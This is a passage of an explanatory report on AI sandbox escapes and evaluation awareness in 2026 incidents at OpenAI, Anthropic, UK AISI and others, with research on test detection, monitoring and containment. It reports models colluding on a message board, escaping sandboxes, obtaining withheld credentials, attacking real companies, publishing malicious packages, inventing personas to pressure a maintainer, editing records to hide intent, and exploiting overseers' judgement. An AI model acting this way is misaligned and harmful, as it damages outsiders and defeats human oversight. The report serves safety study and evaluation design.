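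Agents used the board to influence one another as well as to share information. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised that the task did not authorise this. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. A limit on message length would not have helped, because the first agent already knew the plan and two letters were enough. But some agents left the board when they saw what the others were doing, and one rejected another agent's proposal to email a dataset's owner to ask for access.

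The mirror also preserved the agents' progress between runs. Evaluations normally prevent this by starting each agent afresh, much as Babcock and colleagues recommend. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left in the mirror and used it to regain administrator access.

A leak during training may have lasting effects on the model. In its later review of one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack, OpenAI found that serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, became much more common during the run. OpenAI thinks this behaviour grew out of legitimate training in teamwork and was then reinforced by rewards. If so, repairing the mirror removed one channel but did not undo the model's learned tendency to look for others.

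### An escape that Anthropic requested

Anthropic had observed a sandbox escape during a test a few months earlier. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes the test. An early version of the model could use a secured sandbox computer, and a simulated user told it to try to escape and find a way to message the researcher running the test.

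The sandbox was supposed to reach only a few chosen services, but the model gained broad access to the internet. The researcher found out from an unexpected email.

The user had asked the model to escape, so the test is evidence that it could get out, but not that it wanted to. Anthropic was more concerned that the model then posted details of its method, without being asked, on several public but hard-to-find websites. This was not a full escape, because the model itself was running on other computers. It did not show that it could reach Anthropic's internal systems or its own weights, the learned numbers it would need to operate independently.

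Early versions of Mythos Preview also broke rules during ordinary work. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, including several in which the model obtained credentials that staff had deliberately withheld. The company interprets these incidents as reckless attempts to finish a task, with no hidden goal. It had introduced a 24-hour round of safety tests before it let staff use the model as an agent, which ended with a recommendation to proceed. Its automated audits had not revealed how serious the problem could become because they could not easily reproduce long sessions on networked computers.

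*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) measures the same ability more systematically. Researchers added vulnerabilities to containers, ranging from configuration mistakes to kernel flaws, and found that language models could identify and exploit them. Within two months of publication, Mythos Preview had scored too high on the public version of the benchmark for it to measure any further improvement. Because the researchers planted the weaknesses, a model that does well on the benchmark can't necessarily break out of a carefully maintained container, though it can probably break out of a poorly maintained one.

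### Escape or open door?

Other sandboxes failed in the summer of 2026 without any break-in. Irregular, an outside company that tests the hacking skills of Meta's models, accidentally gave one of them internet access through a misconfiguration, a case Meta was investigating. According to Meta's statement in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), the model then exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. Anthropic traced four incidents with its own models to a misconfiguration in one partner's tests. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that Irregular insisted its cases did not amount to a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action".

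A similar account comes from Frontier Security, which tested Kimi K3, rather than from Moonshot, the Chinese company that made the model. According to The Next Web (2026), a misconfiguration had left the sandbox's internet connection open. The model copied the test's answers from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but it did not attack anyone.

Frontier had used the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, and the two disagree about who was at fault. Callahan (2026), in *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark*, reports that Frontier believed it was using the default settings, while the institute blames specific configuration choices. The software can generate container settings that restrict internet access, but users can override them or run a model's commands without a sandbox.

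Frontier proposes making the strictest isolation the default, so that testers have to request network access. This is sensible no matter who was responsible for the leak. If a tester forgot a setting, the test would not run, which is easier to notice than an open connection.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models got out by exploiting an unknown vulnerability, whereas Anthropic's used a path that was already open. Anthropic calls its own cases closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure (a harness is the software that connects a model to its tools), but concedes that the distinction is not perfectly sharp.

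| Test | Access the testers intended | How the model reached the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's test of Mythos Preview | A few chosen services | Broke through the restrictions after a user told it to escape |
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | The package mirror | Exploited unknown flaws in the mirror |
| Irregular's tests of Anthropic and Meta models | No internet | Used a connection that was open by mistake |
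| Frontier's test of Kimi K3 | No internet | Used a connection that was open by mistake |
| The UK AI Security Institute's tests | Full internet | Used the access it had, then acted against people outside the test |

OpenAI's models clearly escaped, but poor configuration contributed there too. The first message board required only a shared login, and on 19 July the agents exploited a publicly known kernel flaw still present on one of OpenAI's machines.

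Whether a model escaped through an undiscovered flaw or used a connection that was left open makes little difference to the companies affected. The distinction matters most when choosing a remedy. A tester can find an open connection by checking for one before the test, but no checklist will include a flaw that nobody has discovered.

### OpenAI's repairs and their cost

On 20 July OpenAI's responders blocked ExploitGym, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They cut the research sandboxes off from outside networks and later removed the package mirror from that environment. By 25 July the company had stopped all training and use of the model behind the attack and of models derived from it.

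In its new design, OpenAI assumes that some part of the barrier will fail. High-risk code must now run inside virtual machines. The sandbox and the surrounding cluster have separate network controls, so a single compromised service should no longer open a route to the internet. As in Lampson's rule, OpenAI prohibits high-risk workloads from having even a "transitive" connection, one that passes through another system. It is also developing tools that use its own models to test the barriers regularly.

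This resembles the nested, dissimilar layers that Babcock and colleagues recommended. It is hard to know in advance whether the two sets of controls would fail independently, especially if the same staff configure both.

The work delayed OpenAI's research. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August, and many smaller jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure environments. OpenAI also expanded its automated monitoring of what models do and how they reason. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

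Another reason for the pause was early evidence that Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the pause was the first time the company had paused aspects of development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI's later account, *Path to Astra*, says the company paused after the incident to strengthen its training infrastructure.

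Babcock and colleagues predicted that competing teams would reject heavy containment. OpenAI did accept a delay, but only after a breach, and the pause lasted two weeks. A stricter test of the prediction would be whether a laboratory adopts such isolation before anything goes wrong.

Some measures that took much less work also had a large effect. OpenAI built a new evaluation to see how often models tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. With the instructions and surrounding software of its public products in place, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100. This is encouraging for ordinary use, but researchers remove such safeguards to measure a model's maximum ability, so the sandbox then has to contain the model without them.

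### Do realistic tests need the live internet?

A fully disconnected sandbox would have prevented most of these incidents, but Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that controlled internet access is "at times critical for realistic evaluations". Real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may underestimate how much a model could help them, and a developer may then release the model with safeguards that are too weak. Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview gives this argument some support, since the audits that missed the problem were the ones that could not reproduce long sessions on networked computers.

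The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave models internet access to measure their maximum ability, Scientific American reported. According to AISI, agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The lack of any network sandboxing surprised the programmer Simon Willison most. With the models' hacking filters also switched off, he thought it entirely unsurprising that they attacked real targets.

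Live internet access can also make a test less informative. If Frontier had not noticed that Kimi K3 had copied the answers, it would have recorded a high score for defensive skill that the model had not demonstrated. OpenAI's agents read the research paper and code for ExploitGym online, which gave them ideas about how the scorer worked but did not help them solve the tasks as intended. Evaluators who give a model open internet access therefore have to distinguish solving a problem from finding someone else's solution, which gets harder as more tests and answers appear online.

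The other objection is the risk to people who never agreed to take part. Irregular found that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The rate is low, but the company runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, typically in two or three days. At a rate of one in 10,000, 10,000 simulations would have a 63% chance of producing at least one incident. Irregular also points out that harmful activity is hard to spot in the logs, because suspicious behaviour is expected in a hacking test.

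A saved or filtered version of the web might offer a compromise. OpenAI now limits high-risk workloads to a cached service, for specific purposes only, while other research can fetch live pages case by case. Such a service needs to control what agents send as strictly as what they read. In May, agents used OpenAI's existing web cache and login details that other people had exposed to create a repository on Hugging Face.

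A saved copy also can't respond, so an agent can read a company's website in it but can't open an account there or write to an employee. To study those steps, testers have to supply imitation companies and staff. This makes the sandbox more like a simulated world, although the model in it already knows about the real one.

Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against risk, and Irregular has promised to publish proposals for common standards. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reported that some security specialists had criticised the companies' sandbox designs. Irregular thinks that better use of existing safeguards could have prevented most such incidents, but that this may not remain true as models improve.

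Cutting off the internet creates a new problem if tasks still depend on it. The spreadsheet task of 8 May was impossible only because the sandbox was offline, and the agent responded by probing the package mirror. Testers who cut the connection must also find and remove such tasks, which is difficult in a large training run. OpenAI is therefore also training its models by rewarding them when they report that a task is broken or stop.

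## Can an AI tell a test from the real world?

A test can mislead the testers even if the sandbox holds perfectly. An AI that realizes it is being tested may behave better than it would elsewhere, so the testers learn little about how it acts when it thinks nobody is checking. An AI may also mistake real computers for part of a test and attack them, believing it cannot hurt anyone. In 2026, researchers found signs of the first problem in several new models, and the second contributed to attacks on real companies.

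### How a model recognises a test

METR (2026) uses "evaluation awareness" for cases in which an AI system "detects that it is in an evaluation". *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) mentions an early case involving Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in 2024. Researchers hid a sentence about pizza toppings among documents on unrelated subjects and asked the model a question that only this sentence answered. The model found the sentence. Although it had no advance knowledge of the test, it noticed that the sentence did not belong and added that somebody might have put it there to check whether it was paying attention.

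The format of a question is another clue, since people rarely ask a chatbot to choose between options A, B, C and D. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) studied six fairly small models and found that the smaller ones relied on format, while the larger ones often reasoned about the situation. Rewriting a test as an ordinary request may therefore disguise it better from a small model than from a large one. In the same study, combining such rewriting with changes to the models' internal activity altered their behaviour about 71% of the time on 200 prompts that had made them strongly suspicious.

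Agents have more to examine, because a simulated company needs servers, files and colleagues that are consistent with one another. A model can also check a website's security certificate or compare a famous software project with what it learned about that project in training. In Anthropic's simulated tests, a language model plays the human characters, and Anthropic concedes that their messages may sound machine-written. Developers could remove some clues by keeping certain knowledge out of training, but today's leading models have already been trained on a great deal of text about how people test AI.

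### How much awareness researchers have measured

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, a 2025 paper by Joe Needham and colleagues, measured how well models can tell tests from real use. The team collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each one was to come from a test. They scored the answers by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test example a higher probability of being a test than a randomly chosen example of real use. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents at work than on chats.

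Other researchers look for awareness inside the model with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied probes to six open-weight models and separated test prompts from real ones in all six, with an AUC above 0.7. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) probed 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that awareness rises with size along a power law, so each doubling in size multiplies the measured awareness by roughly the same factor. A successful probe shows that a model represents the difference between test and real prompts, but the model may never use that information.

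Developers also count how often a model mentions a test without prompting. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, put this at about 13% of transcripts in one set of automated tests. By February 2026 the problem was serious enough to interfere with outside testing. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the testing company Apollo Research saw so much evaluation awareness in an early version that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. (Alignment here means that a model acts as its developers intend.)

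The UK AI Security Institute built a larger test after an incident of its own that July. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) placed eight recent models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Each model had permission to attack a particular target and had already failed several times. The researchers checked whether it would attack outsiders instead, such as a volunteer who maintains free software.

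They measured two kinds of suspicion. Simulation awareness is the belief that the websites or tool results are fake. Evaluation awareness, in their narrower sense, is the belief that the exercise is a test of alignment. Hacking exercises normally have simulated parts, so a model can recognize that a server is fake without suspecting that anyone is judging its conduct.

In 89% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for every other model. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, but identified that purpose 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards. This gap matters when reading studies like Needham's, because a model can often recognise a test when asked without having thought about it while it worked.

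### Does awareness change behaviour?

Anthropic's researchers suppressed the activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that is associated with recognising a test, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. Part of its good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on recognising tests.

Results from the UK institute's simulated challenges are harder to interpret. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave when it didn't.

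| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
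| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models improved greatly after Mythos 5, but they also became much more likely to suspect an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement would persist outside a test. In a related experiment, they found that models that suspected a test generally did not attack, and they think this partly explains Opus 5.5's good results. GPT-5.5's score of zero is also weak evidence of restraint, because the model mostly held back when an attack looked impractical.

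Simulation awareness seems to have the opposite effect. In a similar simulated exercise, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model believed something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 usually thought the whole environment was a simulation, but in 24% of its harmful runs it accepted that the systems were real and thought the people were bots or actors.

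Anthropic concludes that believing it is in a simulation appears to make a model more willing to cause harm. But the models were right that the exercise was simulated, and an attack on a website that doesn't exist is hard to count as misconduct. A test can therefore hide bad behaviour if the model suspects it is being judged, or exaggerate it if the model suspects the target is fake.

### What a passed test is worth

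A small calculation shows how quickly awareness makes good results uninformative. Suppose a laboratory gives a new system even odds of being safe. A safe system passes every test. An unsafe one suspects a test 90% of the time and then behaves well, but when it suspects nothing it misbehaves half the time. Its chance of passing one test is

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

If the tests are independent, an unsafe system passes ten in a row with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a system with ten passes is safe is

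0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.60) ≈ 0.63.

Ten clean results have raised the laboratory's confidence only from 50% to about 63%. The answer depends heavily on how often an unsafe system becomes suspicious:

| How often an unsafe system suspects a test | Its chance of passing each test | Chance that a system is safe after ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.50 | 99.9% |
| Half the time | 0.75 | 94.7% |
| 90% of the time | 0.95 | 62.5% |
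| 99% of the time | 0.995 | 51.3% |
| Always | 1 | 50% |

More tests help, but slowly. With suspicion at 90%, the laboratory would need 90 passes in a row to become 99% confident, compared with seven if the system never suspected anything.

The assumption that the tests are independent is also optimistic. Tests in a set often share a format, a simulator and a writing style, so a system that recognises one may recognise them all. Suppose nine in ten unsafe systems recognise every test in the set and the rest recognise none. The laboratory's confidence would then never exceed 53%, even after a million tests. Ten tests that different teams built in different ways would provide better evidence than a thousand built from one template.

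Failing a test is evidence that a system is unsafe, because a safe system would have passed. A model that attacks someone in a simulation may have known that the victim was fake, which would make the failure less alarming. But Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence, partly because some models have claimed to be in a simulation when they were doing real work.

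Ordinary use also provides evidence. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Ordinary use lacks the artificial features of a test, but few users give a model the chance to do something catastrophic, so weeks without an incident are little evidence of how it would act if given that chance.

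### Anthropic's three incidents

After OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. The six runs formed three incidents, each affecting a different organisation. In each run, the model had to find a hidden piece of data belonging to a fictional company. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in Irregular's tests had left the internet open. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could search.

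Four of the runs involved Claude Opus 4.7. After failing to find the data, it found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, broke into its systems, took user data and deleted an account.

Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for the programming language Python. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One system exposed its login details, which the model used to enter that company's database.

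Early in this run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real. It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, because it did not recognise the authorities that vouched for the websites' certificates and the computers gave the date as 2026. The authorities and the date were both genuine. A model's knowledge ends some time before its release, so the correct date can look like a future one. When the security scanners installed its package, the model took them for scripted actors.

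The third model was an internal research model of roughly the same ability. Its assigned target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model reached the internet while searching for it. It ran experiments to check whether this internet was real, concluded that it was inside a sealed replica, and broke into a company's web application. Much later, it noticed the name of a real company, declared the system off limits and stopped.

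| Model | What it concluded about its targets | What it did next | What stopped it in later experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | Continued | A clear statement that it had no permission |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated, despite early doubts | Continued | An explicit statement that the target was on the public internet |
| Internal research model | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | Stopped | Reasoning that began by accepting the target as real |

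In July, Anthropic thought the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they encountered was part of the exercise. It was cautiously encouraged that the newest of the three had stopped unprompted. By September it had withdrawn much of this assessment. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs from what they wrote, and it attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness.

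The main evidence comes from showing fresh copies of each model what the original had seen, one item at a time. Copies of Mythos 5 judged 79% of the items to be from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly interpreted only about 1% of them that way. For the research model, the figures were 66% and 31%. Both models could recognise the evidence but interpreted it differently when it conflicted with their task.

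Anthropic also paused copies of the Mythos 5 transcript at different points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged this up to 88% of the time. Fewer than 200 steps later, the figure had fallen to about 15%.

Stronger evidence that the internet was real changed what Mythos 5 said more than what it did. When the researchers replayed the moment before it committed to the plan and added signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead with the plan about 45% of the time with or without the added signs. An explicit statement that the target was on the public internet always stopped that plan, although in 22% of replays the model then looked for a simulated target for the same attack.

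Opus 4.7's behaviour depended mainly on permission. It already accepted that the company was real, and adding a record showing that the business was years old made almost no difference in replays. In unaltered replays it acted against the company's site about 69% of the time. A notice denying permission reduced this to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were harmless reading. A direct instruction reduced it to zero. When Anthropic asked whether it had authorisation, it usually said yes, but when asked who had authorised it, it always conceded that nobody had.

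The research model's decision to stop seems to have been partly luck. In replays from the point where it had recognised the real company, it backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. It quit much more readily when it had a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, using it every time within four turns of losing its target.

A fourth incident shows that a model can do harm without believing it is in a simulation. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own task impossible and tried to give up. The command for giving up did not work, and the model went on to break into a stranger's computer, which it took to be part of the exercise. Anthropic's first search missed this incident, which came to light in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

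Anthropic found no single cause in its training. Many of its training environments are simulations, so a model may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. For Mythos 5, the company had also left out some environments that reward a model for accepting failure, partly because staff found the version without them more usable, but it now considers that a mistake.

Some remedies are simple. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to verify the sandbox before every evaluation, confirm that the task can be solved, and phrase limits as instructions. A prompt should say "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because the second statement is false if someone leaves a connection open. A model that relies on that false statement has reason to treat every website it reaches as fake. The instruction applies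 whether or not a connection exists.

Instructions can lose their effect, however. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder of the permitted targets, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) deliberately gave the models it was testing internet access, partly so that they could download tools. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two simulated networks, in which seven models tried to find protected data over 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single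 run.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When somebody publicly questioned the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The model also sent deceptive messages to other real people and left public notes for agents working on the same challenge. Some of those agents later found and used the accounts it had left behind.

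The institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and stopped all runs within an hour of the alert. It found no resulting real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on people being vigilant, not on any technical barrier.

The task was part of the cause, because in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without exceeding the intended limits. In other runs, the agent had everything it needed and still exceeded them. Nobody had told it either to deceive anyone or not to.

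When UK AISI published its report in August, it could not say when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it had believed the situation was a fictional test. It also could not estimate how likely such behaviour would be under other conditions.

During the attack, Mythos 5 had called its victims "personas", as though they weren't real. To find out how much this belief mattered, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident in a simulation for an October follow-up. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on in long tasks, each time adding information that the maintainer was real or had nothing to do with the test. After about four edits, the model said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would harm real people and was out of scope. But it still attacked in every sample after 16 edits. When the researchers added a section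 headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 samples.

The model's reasons were often poor. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers use such assistants too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the mistakes were merely careless, some would probably have supported the opposite conclusion. This pattern is the best evidence for their view that the model engaged in motivated reasoning, in which the wish to finish the task shaped its judgement of the facts.

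Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. When the researchers instead asked simply whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between words and actions. The researchers left out GPT-6 Astra because it recognized the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

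These experiments show that Mythos 5 could tell the difference when asked, but what it believed during the attack remains uncertain, because its written reasoning and its later answers both come from the model under investigation. For its own PyPI incident, Anthropic therefore also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated at 234 steps, and at 44 of these the tool found an internal signal that the surroundings were real. The tool's translations are sometimes made up, so Anthropic treats this as weak evidence.

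### Keeping an AI unsure whether it is still in training

Some people have suggested using an AI's doubt about whether it is being tested to make it behave well. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considered an AI that thinks it might be living in a simulation and therefore tries to please whoever runs the simulation. In a more practical version, an AI loses reward if it betrays its operators during training, so if it can never be sure that training has ended, it has a reason to behave well indefinitely.

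How sure the AI must be depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to still being in training, *L* its loss if it betrays its operators there, and *G* its gain if it does so in the real world. It does better by behaving well when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *G*, or equivalently *p* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*).

If an AI would lose as much by misbehaving in training as it would gain by misbehaving in the real world, it behaves well as long as it thinks it is more likely than not in training. If the gain is 999 times the loss, it behaves well only when it is more than 99.9% sure that it is still in training. Control of the real world could be worth far more to an AI than one bad score, so a small chance that it is still in training may not restrain it.

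Developers could try to increase *L*, for instance by making clear that they will shut down or retrain a system that misbehaves. But this works only if the AI cares about those consequences. An AI that has learned some goal other than reward may not mind a low score, although it might still try to avoid retraining that would replace its goal.

A very capable AI may also have little trouble recognising the real world, because it would be the first large place it had seen. The real world would also contain a credible explanation of where the AI and its operators came from, and far more computing power than the AI uses. People's reactions would be hard to fake too. If the AI made brilliant trades on a stock market, a simulator could invent a billion trades in response, but it would struggle to make them look like the responses of a billion intelligent people. Putting the AI through several simulations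 before releasing it does not help if the real world is visibly different from all of them.

Developers could interfere with the AI's memory so that small simulated worlds seem large, and the AI can't later treat a world's apparent size as evidence that it is real. They would then have to falsify every check the AI made. For example, it might factor a huge number with the computing power it thinks it has, then use the result throughout its later work, where a false answer would cause errors. Developers who understood the AI well enough to anticipate all this could probably use that understanding to make it trustworthy. An AI that knew its developers altered its thoughts would also have good reason to protect itself from them.

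A better reply from supporters of simulated worlds is to control what the AI learns from the start. This works better for an AI raised in a simbox than for a language model that has already read about our world.

The incidents of 2026 offer evidence both for and against the proposal. Mythos 5 looked at the real internet and insisted that it was fake, which suggests that today's models, at least, can stay confused for a long time. This weakens the objection that an AI will see through any deception. But the models' confusion did not make them safe. The proposal needs the AI to think that somebody may be judging it, whereas Mythos 5 thought that there was nobody to hurt. A developer who makes an AI unsure about reality can't easily choose which of these conclusions it will draw.

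Even the right kind of doubt protects people only as long as the AI has it. It also makes tests less informative, as the calculation with ten passed tests shows, because we can't infer much from an AI's good behaviour under suspicion about how it would behave without that suspicion.

A safer goal is an AI that behaves acceptably whether or not it is in a simulation. Models may not be able to tell reliably whether they are in one, so Anthropic objects to them inferring that aggressive actions are acceptable in a simulation, even when they really are in one. An AI that treated every doubtful target as real would not need to tell the difference. It would be less useful for hacking tests, where testers want it to attack realistic targets, so testers would have to name the permitted targets explicitly.

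## What do researchers learn by watching, and can watching influence them?

To learn whether an AI behaves acceptably, researchers have to watch it, and the design of its container largely determines what they can see.

### What each design lets researchers see

In a text-only box, researchers see only the AI's answers. They can ask the same question in ten different ways and compare the replies, but the AI chooses every word knowing that somebody will read it. If they ask whether it would steal from a neighbour, they can't check its answer against its behaviour. In a simulated world, they could give the AI a neighbour with an unlocked barn full of grain and watch what it does. The simulation also records where everything is, so researchers can compare what the AI says it did with what happened to the grain.

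Watching an AI's behavior takes a long time. Cannell assumed that an AI would need about 20 years of experience to develop in his simbox. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need nearly 90 years to watch all of it at normal speed, and Cannell wants to compare many designs in many worlds. In practice, researchers would see samples, alarms and summaries, and would depend on whoever or whatever selected them.

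Researchers with access to the model itself can collect two other kinds of evidence, whether the model is in a box or a simulated world. The first is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many language models write out before they act. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring it as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The second is the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes to produce each word.

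### Why observing opens a channel

Chalmers argues that a perfectly leakproof simulated world would be pointless, because an AI that has no effect on anyone outside is of no use or interest to them. To get anything from the AI, people must at least be able to observe it. But what they observe depends on what the AI did, so a world they can observe is not perfectly leakproof: information has left it and begun to affect them.

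The people who watch the AI, or their colleagues, also control whether it is released. They presumably have some way to connect it to the internet or give it a robot body, and many of the benefits they hope for may require them to do so. If the AI's behaviour convinced them to release it, it could leave without defeating any software. Chalmers thought that a superintelligence might attempt this even without evidence of observers, simply because somebody might have designed its world.

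According to Wood's report of the 2009 talk, people's reactions should be hidden from the AIs because the AIs could use them to manipulate their observers. Under one-way observation, the AIs could still influence observers, as a radio speaker can influence listeners, but they couldn't tell what was working. That would make deliberate manipulation much harder.

The argument shows that watching must have some influence on researchers, but not how much. A researcher who sees only whether a tripwire went off receives one bit of information, while one who watches a simulated village for months may grow fond of the people in it. *The AGI Containment Problem* suggests matching the precautions to the AI's ability. Beyond some level of intelligence, nobody should hold two-way conversations with an untrusted AI, and beyond a higher level, people should treat "even log files and metrics" with great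 care. An AI allowed to produce only images might still hide messages in them. The paper does not explain how a laboratory would recognise either level of intelligence.

Direct messages are the best-documented form of influence, as in the experiments where a language model out-argued champion debaters. An AI that writes to persuade must at least suspect that it has a reader. It can influence researchers without suspecting this through records, or through their choice of which systems to keep.

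### Records that shape a reader's judgement

The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face provides some evidence that a record can change how its reader judges the events in it. The readers were mostly AIs, as Wijk and colleagues gave most of their roughly 1,300 transcripts to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents often supervised further agents, and together they wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The six days of work used roughly $400,000 in computing credits.

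The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, and it suggested the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change and the attacker might have believed the repository's owner had too.

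Wijk and colleagues think this bias probably affected their own impressions, because they could not read every transcript closely enough to check the summaries. They warn that their anecdotes may be too charitable about deception or make the agents' teamwork seem more impressive than it was.

The attackers do not seem to have been writing for the analysis agents. Whenever the investigators saw an agent explain why it wanted to alter its transcript, it aimed to fool an automated scorer, never a person. The analysis agents' judgement shifted anyway. It is plausible, but has not been demonstrated, that a contained AI could deliberately shift people's judgement through its records alone.

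### Keeping the systems that please

Researchers also use what they see to decide which systems to keep. Suppose a laboratory raises 1,000 versions of an AI in simulated villages and keeps the one that seems kindest. Even if that version had no idea that anyone was watching, the researchers' judgments, including their mistakes, determined which version the laboratory will build on.

A simple model gives an idea of how much those mistakes matter. Let each design's score be

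S = Q + E,

where Q is how well the design really behaves and E is the error in the judges' assessment, such as a knack for looking kind to these particular people. If Q and E follow independent bell curves, the average share of the winner's lead over a typical design that comes from error is

σ_E² ÷ (σ_Q² + σ_E²),

where σ_Q² and σ_E² are the variances, which measure how much Q and E differ from one design to the next. If the variances are equal, half of the winner's apparent advantage is error. If the error has three times the variance, three quarters of the advantage is error. Comparing more designs doesn't change this proportion. The best of a million designs will probably behave better than the best of 1,000, but it will also be better at looking good. Repeating the test with the same judges may not help either, since a knack for charming them works every time. Judges with different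 weaknesses would be more useful.

Selection also carries information into the simulated world. Choosing one design out of 1,024 takes 10 bits of information, so ten rounds of such choices can put up to 100 bits about the researchers' preferences into the surviving design, even if nobody sends it a message. Chalmers's rule against external input therefore can't hold completely if people keep improving the AI between runs.

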